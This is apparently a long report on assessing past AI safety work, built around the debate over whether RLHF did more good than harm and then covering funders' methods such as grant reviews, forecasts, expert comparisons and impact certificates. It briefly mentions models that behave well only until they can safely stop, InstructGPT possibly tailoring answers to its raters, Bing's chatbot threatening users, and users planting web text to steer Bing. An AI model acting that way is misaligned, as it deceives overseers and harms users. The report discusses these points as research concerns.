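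### Whether easy problems win recognition

John Wentworth made a broader complaint in a 2024 essay on the state of the field, comparing alignment researchers to the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. In his account, this can happen without anyone being dishonest. People who choose easy problems produce results, which attract funding and newcomers, who learn to choose similar problems. Those who work on the hardest and most important problems have little to show for years, and many give up or switch to something easier.

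The mechanism is plausible, and it would make a long publication record weak evidence of importance. Wentworth also thinks easy work can do harm. Replying to Dai, he wrote that people who make progress on legible problems often make the illegible ones worse, and gave RLHF as his main example.

But a problem can be both easy and important, and researchers often learn enough to attempt hard problems by solving easy ones. One of Dai's critics described a world in which legible problems are usually the important ones and companies don't wait for solutions. In that world, Dai's advice would draw scarce researchers away from urgent problems and towards fruitless speculation. The critic didn't claim that the real world is like this, but asked for examples of problems that once seemed obscure and are now obviously important. Dai later published a list of problems he had tried to make more legible,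 and said that some had become so, perhaps partly because of his efforts.

Difficulty is also a poor substitute for importance. A researcher without results after five years may be working on a very important problem or a badly posed one. Funders could test Wentworth's charge by asking specialists to rate the importance and difficulty of open problems, and storing the ratings. If the easy problems later brought their solvers far more citations and grants than equally important hard ones, he would have a strong case. Ratings collected after the problems were solved wouldn't settle it, because solved problems tend to look easier than they were, and famous ones tend to look more important.

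## A worked case: reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF is among the most cited work that AI safety researchers have produced, and they still disagree about whether it did more good than harm. Wentworth thinks it made hidden problems worse. Some think it set off the commercial race in AI, while others think it made more ambitious safety research possible. Two of the people involved used numbers in their argument about it, so we can see which ones matter.

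### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano first wrote about training AI systems on people's evaluations in 2015. Most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical, because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered testing the idea with feedback from a computer program. His manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him to use real people.

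He and his colleagues published the results in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which applied the method to simulated robots and Atari video games. They calculated that 5,000 human judgements took about five hours and would cost $36 at the American minimum wage. Other researchers had already trained systems on human preferences, and the paper cites a formal framework from 2012.

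In mid-2017, an attempt to use the method on a language model didn't look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year and built a larger team, which got RLHF working on language models in 2019. Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team and improved the method in a project on summarising text. When Christiano left at the start of 2021, some of his colleagues were already preparing RLHF for use in OpenAI's products.

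Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the resulting models, called InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next piece of text, and hired about 40 contractors. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate examples of good answers to about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of a larger set of prompts, and the team used the rankings for RLHF. For the largest model, this final stage took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

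In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained for conversation using methods similar to InstructGPT's. Analysts at UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and could recall no consumer internet service that had grown faster. The InstructGPT paper had about 13,000 citations by 2025.

### Christiano's defence

In 2023 Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. He mainly argued that researchers had to build a basic solution before they could make progress on harder problems. He had always expected RLHF to fail in some situations, such as when people can't tell whether an answer is good, or when a model behaves well only until it can safely stop. He wanted to work on remedies such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. But those remedies also involve training models on expensive human judgements, so he needed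 to show that such training was practical.

A working version also helped researchers decide what to study. According to Christiano, much of the earlier alignment work was necessary only if learning from human feedback took far too many judgements, and RLHF showed that it didn't. It is also easier to interest people in a flaw they can observe in a real system than in one predicted for a system nobody has built.

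He thought the harm was small. He argued that imitating good answers worked nearly as well commercially, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their profits. He also expected a delay to be partly temporary. If AI systems had stayed awkward to use, people would have underestimated them for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they realized what the systems could do. People in the field call this stored-up progress an overhang.

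Christiano later added what he called a wild guess about his own influence. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had made him one of the 100 people who sped up AI progress most, though not one of the top ten. He estimated that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, which might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. They cover only his own contribution, so the whole team's effect would be larger.

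He found the most convincing argument against his work's importance to be that researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on something that worked at a smaller scale. Most of the follow-up methods didn't work well even on models as large as GPT-3, and began to work only later. He had expected them to succeed on much smaller models and was wrong by a factor of about 100.

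### Habryka's $10 billion

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so explained most of ChatGPT's success. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He doubted that another company would soon have done the same, because none had in the year and a half he counted since GPT-3. The gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

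Christiano thought other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users and made it easy for them to try, and most people hadn't realised how good language models had become. He thought they would have found out soon anyway, perhaps when OpenAI released GPT-4. He also objected that if every important event in AI received this much credit for investment, the total would be far more than investment could have varied.

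Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and guessed that it could easily vary by half depending on events. If successful products accounted for half of that variation, their share was $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would need to be responsible for 8% to 20% of that share to account for $10 billion, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product so far.

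Christiano hadn't realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment. On that definition, $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, and he was probably happy to agree. He also conceded that his objection about totals was too strong, because independent effects partly cancel out. A hundred independent events that each move investment up or down by $10 billion typically move the total by about $100 billion, not $1 trillion.

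They still disagreed about what the money did. Christiano estimated that a 2% to 5% rise would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that money attracted by ChatGPT would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment, making each dollar perhaps three to five times as harmful. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, and worried that the arrival of Google and Microsoft would make regulation harder.

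Another commenter thought Habryka's total was too high and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies. With that total, $10 billion would be a 20% increase and would matter much more. But the main problem with all these estimates is that they describe the release of ChatGPT. To judge RLHF, we also need to know how much of ChatGPT's effect would have disappeared without RLHF.

### Ngo's critique and the replies

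Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) extends the criticism from RLHF to much of the field. Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that people with safety motives did a large part of the work that made AI more capable. Kulveit's complaint about the lack of credit for restraint was a reply to this essay.

According to Ngo, safety researchers helped build the first RLHF chatbots at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. They often argued that somebody else would do the work if they didn't, but that person would most likely have been another safety researcher making the same argument. He adds that Christiano, Irving and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team after Christiano, had justified RLHF as a step towards better ways of supervising AI, but in Ngo's view those mostly never followed.

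He also describes how RLHF may have sped up AI before ChatGPT. Early language models were too weak to learn much from human feedback, which gave researchers a reason to build stronger ones. Amodei argued for larger models partly for this reason, and Irving supported him. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed the strategy inside the company. Christiano has said that safety researchers' involvement in training language models is a better argument that harm was done than RLHF is.

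Ngo complains that researchers can nearly always imagine an alternative history that justifies what they wanted to do anyway. He finds Christiano's defence suspicious partly because its original version didn't mention ChatGPT. He doesn't claim to know that the acceleration was bad for the world.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check, wrote one of the most detailed replies. He said he would have made the same choices in Christiano's position, and that he ought to change course if those choices had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had assumed the benefits were close to zero without examining them.

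Marks defended RLHF as the right method to study first. If researchers had gone straight to debate and got good results, they couldn't have known whether the debate had helped or human ratings alone had produced the results, because they would have had no simpler system to compare it with. He also expects almost any real progress on alignment to make AI products better, because many of their most obvious faults are alignment faults. Showing that a method sped up AI is therefore not enough to show that it did more harm than good.

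Marks argued that things could have gone worse, pointing out that today's models mostly don't cause the havoc they could, and that people can read a rough account of the models' reasoning. Ngo agreed that much had gone better than expected, but attributed most of it to luck. He didn't think anyone could reliably make the full comparison that Marks wanted.

Another commenter answered that people should still try, since there is no good alternative to reasoning about what would otherwise have happened. Funders have no good alternative either. They have to choose between applicants, and if they refuse to estimate the counterfactual, they will probably rely on recognition.

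Ngo said one piece of evidence moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is usually very critical of AI companies, had praised the team's paper on summarising text because the researchers had expected the method to break down if they pushed it too far, and had measured when it did. If RLHF was a reasonable bet, the researchers deserve less blame, but the effects of their work are the same.

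### What the InstructGPT paper found

Ngo argues that RLHF was essential. As evidence, he writes that OpenAI's contractors preferred a small InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 that was more than 100 times its size and had been through supervised fine-tuning. If this were right, RLHF would have easily beaten supervised fine-tuning, its most obvious substitute.

But Ouyang and colleagues compared the small model with the original GPT-3, which had no supervised fine-tuning. The contractors preferred the small model even when the team added examples to GPT-3's prompt to help it follow instructions. Ngo cites a chart that scores all the models by how often contractors preferred them to the large supervised model. The chart lists the original GPT-3 separately, so the supervised model was only the baseline for scoring. Ouyang and colleagues never claim in the paper's text that the small model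 beat the large supervised one.

The paper does contain the comparison that Ngo needed, between models of the same size. These are the results for the largest InstructGPT model:

| Compared with | How often people preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| The original GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning | 73% |

RLHF therefore made a real difference, and "nearly as well" seems to overstate how well imitation worked. When these percentages are converted to points with the reward formula from the start of this report, InstructGPT is 1.7 points above the original GPT-3 and 1.0 above the supervised model, so RLHF provided a little over half of the total improvement. This estimate is rough, since the same calculation puts the supervised model slightly behind GPT-3 with examples, while Ouyang and colleagues rank it ahead.

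The 73% may also overstate RLHF's advantage. A company that didn't know about RLHF could have spent the money on more examples of good answers, which would have improved the supervised model. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, suggested that InstructGPT had learned to give answers that its particular raters liked. Ngo accepted that this might reduce the small model's lead a lot. Ouyang and colleagues partly tested for this with contractors who hadn't supplied any training data, and these contractors liked InstructGPT about as much. But they came from the same hiring companies as the first group, so they may have had similar tastes.

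Two later OpenAI models provide another comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and used RLHF for text-davinci-003, which it released shortly before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons showing a real but modest improvement. One user who had tested the older model in conversation found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, such as the training data. The older model also learned from human ratings, so it doesn't clearly show what OpenAI would have built without its safety team.

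### Microsoft's chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine that sometimes insulted and threatened users. Habryka saw it as a test of the disagreement. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, the next best method had produced a chatbot that Habryka considered too erratic to sell.

A commenter in the same discussion blamed careless training. The Bing chatbot often repeated itself, but text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though both had been trained without RLHF. Bing also drew on web pages, and some users planted text online to influence its answers.

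*What just happened?* states as fact that Microsoft didn't use RLHF, but gives no source. Even if the claim is correct, one badly trained chatbot can't show how well a careful company would have done with imitation. The Bing case deserves much less weight than the InstructGPT comparison.

### Whether somebody else would have built it

DeepMind and Anthropic both developed RLHF chatbots at about the same time as OpenAI, so without the InstructGPT team, something similar would probably have appeared within months. But Irving had left OpenAI before he led DeepMind's project, Sparrow, and many of Anthropic's researchers had also come from OpenAI. These projects show that InstructGPT was easy to replace, but not that RLHF would have existed without the safety researchers who started it.

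Some evidence suggests that RLHF would have been developed anyway. Ouyang and colleagues list academic projects from 2016 onwards that used human feedback to train systems for translation, conversation and storytelling. Christiano also believed that John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka didn't accept this example, because Schulman had safety motives too.

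Other evidence points the other way. OpenAI had published the method, so other companies only had to copy it, yet Habryka knew of no company without ties to the safety community that had done so before ChatGPT. If such companies had adopted it at a rate of one a year, the chance of seeing none in two and a half years would have been only 8%. At a rate of one every ten years, it would have been 78%. Some may have had secret projects, but Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has said he didn't expect the method to work because it seemed too easy.

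So outsiders may have been slow to adopt RLHF even though they had a usable substitute. LaMDA could hold a fluent conversation in early 2022 without RLHF, but Google hadn't made it freely available to the public. This partly reconciles the two sides. Habryka is probably right that few other people were about to use RLHF, and Christiano may still be right that a chatbot without it would have caused much the same excitement.

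### Which input changes the answer

The following table uses the middle of each man's range for ChatGPT's effect. Habryka attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF, which has the same expected value as a 50% chance that a substitute would have done just as well. The 90% for Christiano is a guess based on his view that imitation would have had a very similar effect. Neither estimated how much RLHF helped safety research, so the figures in that row are invented. They measure the benefit in weeks of the whole field's progress, after allowing for what others would have done.

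| Input | Close to Christiano's view | Close to Habryka's view |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner AGI arrives because of ChatGPT | 2.5 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Chance of an equally good commercial substitute | 90% | 50% |
| How much sooner AGI arrives because of RLHF | 0.25 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Safety progress gained from RLHF | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| Net effect | +3.75 weeks | −5 weeks |

If AGI arrives a week sooner, safety researchers lose a week in which to prepare. RLHF therefore did more good than harm, on this simple measure, if it gained them more time than it cost. The next table combines the two men's inputs to show how large the gain had to be:

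| ChatGPT's effect | Chance of a substitute | Safety gain needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 weeks | 90% | 0.25 weeks |
| 2.5 weeks | 50% | 1.25 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 90% | 1.2 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 50% | 6 weeks |

RLHF is a net benefit in every row except the last if the safety gain is four weeks, but only in the first row if the gain is one week. In the two middle rows, whether RLHF helped or harmed overall therefore depends on the size of the safety gain, which nobody estimated. The argument about $10 billion is decisive only if Habryka is right about both ChatGPT's effect and the lack of a good substitute, and even then a safety gain of more than six weeks would outweigh the harm.

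Christiano's concession suggests the gain may have been small. If the follow-up methods couldn't work until models were much larger, having RLHF years before then helped less than he had hoped. Marks's point about needing a simple method for comparison suggests a larger gain, because almost every later attempt to improve on RLHF could use it as a baseline. An evaluator could narrow the range by listing the safety methods that build on RLHF and asking their developers how long they would have had to wait without it.

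The kind of substitute matters as well as its probability. If another company would have developed RLHF itself a few months later, the benefit and harm of the original work would both be smaller, and the sign of its net effect would probably be the same. But imitation could have produced a similar product without teaching researchers much about learning from human judgements. Christiano's case is strongest in this scenario, because the harm would have happened anyway while the safety benefit depended on RLHF.

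Anyone who makes this argument has to explain why the substitute would have caused the same harm without bringing the same benefits. A commenter on *What just happened?* called it accounting fraud to count the good effects of speeding up AI as counterfactual but not the bad ones. A critic of Christiano's defence made the opposite mistake, reasoning that RLHF was neutral if others would have done it anyway and harmful if they wouldn't. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a better way, can still be valuable, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits.

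The overhang argument could also change the result. If slower progress later offset two thirds of the acceleration, Habryka's six weeks would shrink to two. Ngo rejects this reasoning because work done early usually lets people do more later, and because safety researchers have used it to defend speeding up almost everything. Even Marks thinks the argument looks bad or half-baked in retrospect. One of Ngo's critics still defends a narrower version, in which AI reaches each level of ability sooner but then improves more slowly because companies have fewer chips at that point.

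None of these figures includes the push for larger language models before ChatGPT. If OpenAI did build GPT-3 sooner to meet the needs of RLHF research, the harm could be larger than any figure in the tables.

### Thirteen thousand citations

From the InstructGPT paper's 13,000 citations alone, a reader could safely conclude that it influenced a great deal of research. Teplitskiy and colleagues found in a survey that 21% of citations to papers with 10,000 citations reflected a major influence. At that rate, the InstructGPT paper would have had a major influence on about 2,700 other papers. The survey also covered older work in other fields, so the true number could be quite different, but it is certainly large.

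The citation count could not have shown whether that influence was good. ChatGPT's success probably led to many of the paper's citations, and it is also the main source of the harm that Habryka describes.

Sorting a sample of the citing papers by use would help, but it wouldn't settle whether imitation could have replaced RLHF. The best evidence on that is the 73% figure in the InstructGPT paper. The paper's list of earlier work is also more useful than its citation count for judging replaceability, because it shows who else was already training systems on human feedback.

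## How funders can judge and reward past safety work

People have argued about RLHF in public for more than three years, and no funder can give every past grant that much attention. Grantmakers mostly rely on quicker evidence. According to *What's wrong with grantmaking* (Kim, 2026), they consider an applicant's competence, references and the strength of former colleagues' endorsements. Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform, recruits evaluators with strong track records and pays them 2% of the money they recommend, regardless of what the grants achieve.

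### Manifund's 53-fold return

Manifund (2026) reviewed six of its early successes while raising money for a programme that gives individual "regrantors" a budget to spend on AI safety. In August 2023, four regrantors together gave $143,000 to Timaeus, then a planned six-month project on how structure develops inside a model during training. In June 2026, Timaeus announced it was merging into Resolution, the alignment organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

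Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the early grant as if it had bought shares in a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, which is about 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At that multiple, the $143,000 grant would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the programme's entire budget to date of $5.2 million.

The 20% is a guess. Roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, which would support a share of 50% and a multiple of 133, while a share of 5% would give 13. The calculation also leaves out dilution, the shrinking of investors' stakes each time a startup sells new shares. If Timaeus had issued new shares amounting to a fifth of the company in each of three later rounds, the stake would have grown 27-fold to $3.9 million, less than the programme's budget.

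The main problem is that later funding is a form of recognition, and better inputs wouldn't fix that. The $160 million is what Coefficient Giving will spend on research, not a benefit the research has produced. If Resolution achieves nothing, the multiple will still be 53. Winning one grant can also make it easier to win the next, even when the work is no better.

The multiple also doesn't show what would have happened without the $143,000. Timaeus received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) later that autumn, so it might well have started anyway. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, said that Manifund's money allowed the team to "start months earlier than we otherwise would have", which is a much more modest claim than a 53-fold return. A few months could still be valuable. Manifund cites a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when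 it fully automates AI research. But starting three months earlier in 2023 would help at that point only if the research were still further along as a result.

Manifund's review also contains better evidence than the multiple. Its regrantors were the first to fund some projects, and a grant is more likely to have made a difference when nobody else has funded the project, though another funder might have been about to step in. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, was a part-time operation with a budget of $35,000 a year when Manifund gave it its first outside money, and it now has five full-time staff. Apollo Research is a weaker case, as Manifund acknowledges, because it had already raised $2 million elsewhere.

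Use by outsiders is better evidence of benefit. After six months of independent work, Joseph Bloom received $25,000 to fund six more, which he used to release SAE Lens, a software library for working with sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia got its first $2,500 from Manifund, and DeepMind and Anthropic now use its interpretability tools. A $190,000 grant paid for the WMDP benchmark, a set of about 3,600 questions that researchers use to check whether a model has "unlearned" dangerous knowledge.

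Recipients can also describe what they would have done without the grant. The philosopher Rob Long was about to apply for jobs when a regrantor paid him $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which carried out welfare evaluations of Claude Opus 4. He called the grant "absolutely clutch". Few people criticise a funder they may need again, so funders learn less from such praise than from specific statements that others can check, such as which jobs Long was considering.

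Manifund argues that a few successes can justify a whole programme because most of the value comes from a few grants. That is reasonable when comparing the programme's total benefit with its cost. But to judge a regrantor's judgement, a donor needs to see the failures as well, because someone who makes enough grants will eventually fund a success.

### A strong organisation and a useful next dollar

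A funder who admires Timaeus's record still has to ask what more money would do. According to *Our grantmaking process*, ARM Fund considers how an applicant could use additional money as well as the cost-effectiveness of its existing work.

FutureSearch, a company that makes an AI forecasting tool, used it to assess 18 AI safety proposals that were open at the end of July 2026. For each proposal, the tool estimated the chance of a specified kind of uptake by the end of 2028, such as a government institute documenting its use of a group's tools. It made separate estimates for a donor giving nothing, part of the request or all of it. The estimate for a donor who gives nothing accounts for the chance that others might fund the work instead.

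The comparison avoids a common mistake. Donors tend to choose projects that were likely to succeed anyway, so a high success rate among the projects they fund doesn't show that their money caused the success. Here are five of the proposals, with each gain also divided by the size of the request:

| Proposal | Full request | Chance of uptake without the grant | Chance with the full grant | Gain per $100,000 |
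|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 points |
| Apart Research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% | 2.7 points |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 1.8 points |
| Transluce | $1.96m | 21% | 31% | 0.5 points |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 points |

On these forecasts, Timaeus is more likely than Apart Research to see other safety groups take up its work if neither gets a grant. But full funding raises Apart's chance by 22 percentage points and Timaeus's by only three, presumably because Timaeus now has Resolution's money. So although Manifund considers Timaeus possibly the best AI safety grant of 2023, the forecasts imply that it is one of the least useful places for another donation in 2026.

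The amount matters as well. The first $200,000 raises Apart's chance by ten points, and the remaining $620,000 raises it by only twelve.

The rows aren't fully comparable, because FutureSearch chose a different outcome for each proposal. Two groups using a method from AI Safety Camp may be worth much less than two leading companies using Transluce's tools in official tests. A yes-or-no outcome also misses some benefits. If a grant raised the number of groups using Tarbell-funded journalism from five to fifty, the chance of at least two groups using it would barely change.

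A FutureSearch employee published the forecasts and disclosed the affiliation. Nobody knows yet whether the forecasts are accurate, and even in 2028 only part of them can be checked. If Apart gets its money, funders can compare the 59% with the outcome, but they won't see what would have happened without the grant. A funder could test the predicted gains by funding a random half of a few dozen proposals it finds equally attractive, then comparing uptake in the two halves.

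The tool read about 39 web pages per proposal and contacted none of the applicants. FutureSearch warns that the tool may underweight serious problems that hardly affect the chance of uptake. For example, a project could have a high chance of uptake and still speed up capabilities research.

### Asking experts to compare past work

A funder can ask people who know the field how much past work was worth, instead of forecasting uptake. Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, had six researchers compare 15 pieces of writing, ranging from a web forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. They used an app that showed two pieces at a time, and estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other.

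The app put each rater's answers on a single scale, using Scott Garrabrant and David Manheim's classification of failing measures as the reference, with a value of 1. When a rater's answers implied several values for the same item, the app took their geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. For example, if different chains of comparisons implied that a paper was 60, 20 and 25 times as valuable as the reference, its score was about 31.

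The raters mostly agreed on how to rank the items but disagreed about how much more valuable some were than others. One rater put the best item at about 100,000 times the value of the worst (5.1 orders of magnitude), while another put the ratio at about four trillion (12.6 orders of magnitude). This matters because a funder can't decide how much to spend on something from its rank alone.

Raters also contradicted themselves. One person's chain of comparisons implied that one item was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times. Another rater was generally consistent, but one set of their comparisons implied a ratio of 10 and another implied 50,000 for the same two items.

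Gavin Leech, the rater with the widest range, defended very large gaps between his ratings. He reasoned that a short wiki entry might have 100,000 times fewer readers than an influential book, concern an issue 1,000 times less important and contain 1,000 times fewer new ideas, for a combined factor of 100 billion. Multiplying these factors assumes that each contributes independently and in proportion.

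Linch Zhang, another rater, said he had very little intuition for how much difference past research made unless he had thought about it in depth, because most of the impact depends on whether a few specific things happened. Some raters were unsure whether "value" meant counterfactual value, Shapley value or total value. Each rater spent only an hour or two, so more time and clearer instructions would probably have made the ratings more consistent.

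Sempere suggested that raters should correct their own contradictions, then discuss their reasons with each other, and only then combine their estimates. A follow-up tried something similar on nine AI safety grants from 2018. The same person's estimates from two methods often didn't overlap, but after an hour of discussion, the group's ranges mostly did. The raters may have learned facts from each other or deferred to whoever sounded most certain.

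Surveys can reach more people, but they usually don't assess past work. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical research from 1 to 5. Importance was how far solving an area's problems would reduce severe harm, and tractability was how much progress another $10 million would bring in two years. The researchers multiplied the two average ratings to score each area's promise.

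These are judgements about future work. An area can be promising because earlier researchers achieved little in it, so a high score doesn't show that the papers already published there were valuable.

The sample was also small. The researchers invited 515 people, and 53 took part, each rating only the areas they knew. The top area, predicting which abilities appear as models grow, averaged 5.00 for importance, based on three people's ratings. If one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, the area would have dropped from first place to below fifth. The team mainly recruited people who had published in these areas and may favor their own subject. The ratings will be more useful in a few years as a dated record of what specialists expected, which can help funders estimate how surprising a later result was.

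### A review that included the failures

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed grants from a fund that pools donations to reduce long-term risks, including those from AI. He took two rounds of grants, at least two years after the money went out, and searched online for what each recipient had done. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and sorted the other 23:

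| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, a success rate of 48%. The outcomes of another six, which account for more than a third of the money, are unknown. If all six succeeded, the rate would be 74%. Sempere at first suspected that grants with no visible output had failed, but he followed up on some and found work that was unpublished or hard to find. A reviewer who searches only the web will mark down people who don't publicise their work.

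The categories compare results with expectations, so a grant could rate well by exceeding low expectations. They also don't measure counterfactual value. One grant rated a success gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views grew from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere pointed out that the value depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change, which view counts don't measure. Miles also had income from his viewers and might have made some of the videos without the grant.

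Recipients who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. This supports judging applicants by their track record, but a funder who requires one will favour people who can afford to work unpaid first.

Most of the individual assessments are still private. Sempere worried that a public verdict could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, especially if the verdict was wrong. Some of the fund's managers saw the private version and found it at least somewhat useful. Publishing the totals while keeping most names private is a sensible compromise, though it prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes.

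### Paying after the results are in

Funders can also pay for past work they judge valuable, which is called retroactive funding. In 2015 Paul Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace tried this by buying "certificates of impact", which are shares in the credit for something already done. Ben Kuhn sold them half the impact of his review of research on donation matching. He said readers should now consider the review only half as much of a good deed on his part. The Impact Purchase's *Impact purchase first round results* (2015) priced an investigation like his at about $1,200, and stressed that its evaluations of the eight submissions were rough.

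Certificates can also pay for work in advance, as Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* describes. An investor buys shares in a project before it starts, and a charitable funder buys them from the investor if the project succeeds.

Suppose a safety project costs $100,000 and has a 20% chance of producing something worth $1 million to a funder, who promises to pay $600,000 for a success. An investor who pays for the project gets back $120,000 on average. Across ten such projects, the funder can expect to pay $1.2 million for two successes worth $2 million, a net gain of $800,000.

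If the funder had given grants to the same ten projects, it would have spent $1 million and gained $1 million. The market is better only if investors choose better projects than the funder would, or if it saves the funder a lot of work. For example, if only 15% of the funder's own choices succeeded, grants would gain $500,000. Impact Markets, a team that built a trading site for certificates, expected such markets to save time because a funder who looks only at finished successes has far fewer projects to evaluate. The team also hoped investors would find people the big funders had never heard of.

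### What the trials found

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander and Manifold Markets ran a trial with 18 small projects related to forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results* reports that investors spent $33,220 and that five judges valued the results at $21,125, based on the median of their estimates. The organisers then paid more for two projects they particularly liked, which raised the total to $31,125. Three of the 18 projects made a profit for their investors.

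The biggest winner was a series of workshops on rationality at the University of Maryland. An investor had bought all the shares in it for $300, and the judges valued it at $7,500 after 60 students came instead of the expected ten. The whole payment went to the investor because the teacher who ran the workshops had priced the shares too low. If retroactive funding is meant to reward researchers, they need to keep some of their own shares.

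Investors put the most money, $8,000, into a project the judges didn't especially want. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news-style website of forecasts, but its creator built it anyway and the judges valued it at $6,000.

The judges disagreed most about Devansh Mehta's attempt to set up an impact market for journalism in India. Four of them recommended fairly low amounts and the fifth recommended $50,000. The median was $1,000, but the average would have been more than $10,000. The fifth judge, Marcus Abramovitch, was also one of the four regrantors who gave Timaeus its first money, so it isn't obvious that a funder should ignore his opinion. Mehta hadn't finished the project, so the judges had to guess how it would turn out, which retroactive funding was supposed to make unnecessary. Six months was too short for this project, and it is too short for most safety research as well.

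Three more trials followed. Manifund (2024) reported that few investors took part and that it still hadn't found a case in which certificates led to better funding decisions. In one trial, the best projects had received no money in advance, so a simple prize would probably have worked as well. In another, investors could back only projects that had failed to win a direct grant. Judges found evaluation slow and tedious, and fewer of them took part each month.

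By 2026 Manifund had concluded that small trials weren't worth the complication. Its account, *What happened to impact markets* (2026), mentions a conference session on the subject that nobody signed up for. It still argues that such markets could coordinate philanthropy on a much larger scale, and proposes demonstrating them with imaginary money first. It also suggests a simpler route, in which safety groups set themselves up as companies so that small funders can buy ordinary shares in them and large funders can pay them for good results.

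### Risky work that turned out well

A certificate can't be worth less than zero. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022) argues that investors may therefore back projects that everyone expects to do harm. They profit if such a project turns out well and lose only what they paid if it turns out badly.

A project might have a 10% chance of doing $1 million worth of good and a 90% chance of doing $500,000 worth of harm. On average it would do $350,000 of net harm, but an investor should be willing to pay up to $100,000 for its certificates. Many AI safety projects could do good or harm, such as publishing a dangerous ability to warn people about it.

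The usual remedy is for funders to pay no more than the project's expected value when it began, which would be nothing in this example. That requires them to set aside what they now know, and hindsight bias makes a successful gamble look safer than it was. The rule also fails if even one rich buyer ignores it, because investors will price certificates by what they expect the most generous buyer to pay.

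Several people suggested that investors should put down a deposit that they lose if the project does harm. In the example, a deposit of about $111,000 would cancel the expected profit, because a 90% chance of losing it is an expected loss of about $100,000. A deposit of $500,000 would match the full harm, but few small investors could afford it, and it would deter them from good projects with some risk. They could buy insurance instead, which would give the insurer a reason to estimate the danger beforehand. Somebody would still have to judge the harm afterwards.

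Impact Markets replied that ordinary prizes have the same weakness and don't routinely cause catastrophes, and that it could remove dangerous projects from its site. The comparison is fair, but it also gives prize committees a reason to be careful. A committee that rewards a paper on a dangerous ability because no one happened to misuse it will encourage the next researcher to take the same chance.

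### Should a prize pay for work that would have happened anyway?

One critic saw no point in awarding the AI Alignment Prize to a long paper that was already under way if the aim was to stimulate new work. Christiano answered that prizes should reward good output whether or not they caused it. He wanted people who do high-quality alignment work to have plenty of money, and refusing to pay for work that would have happened anyway would leave more money with him and less with researchers.

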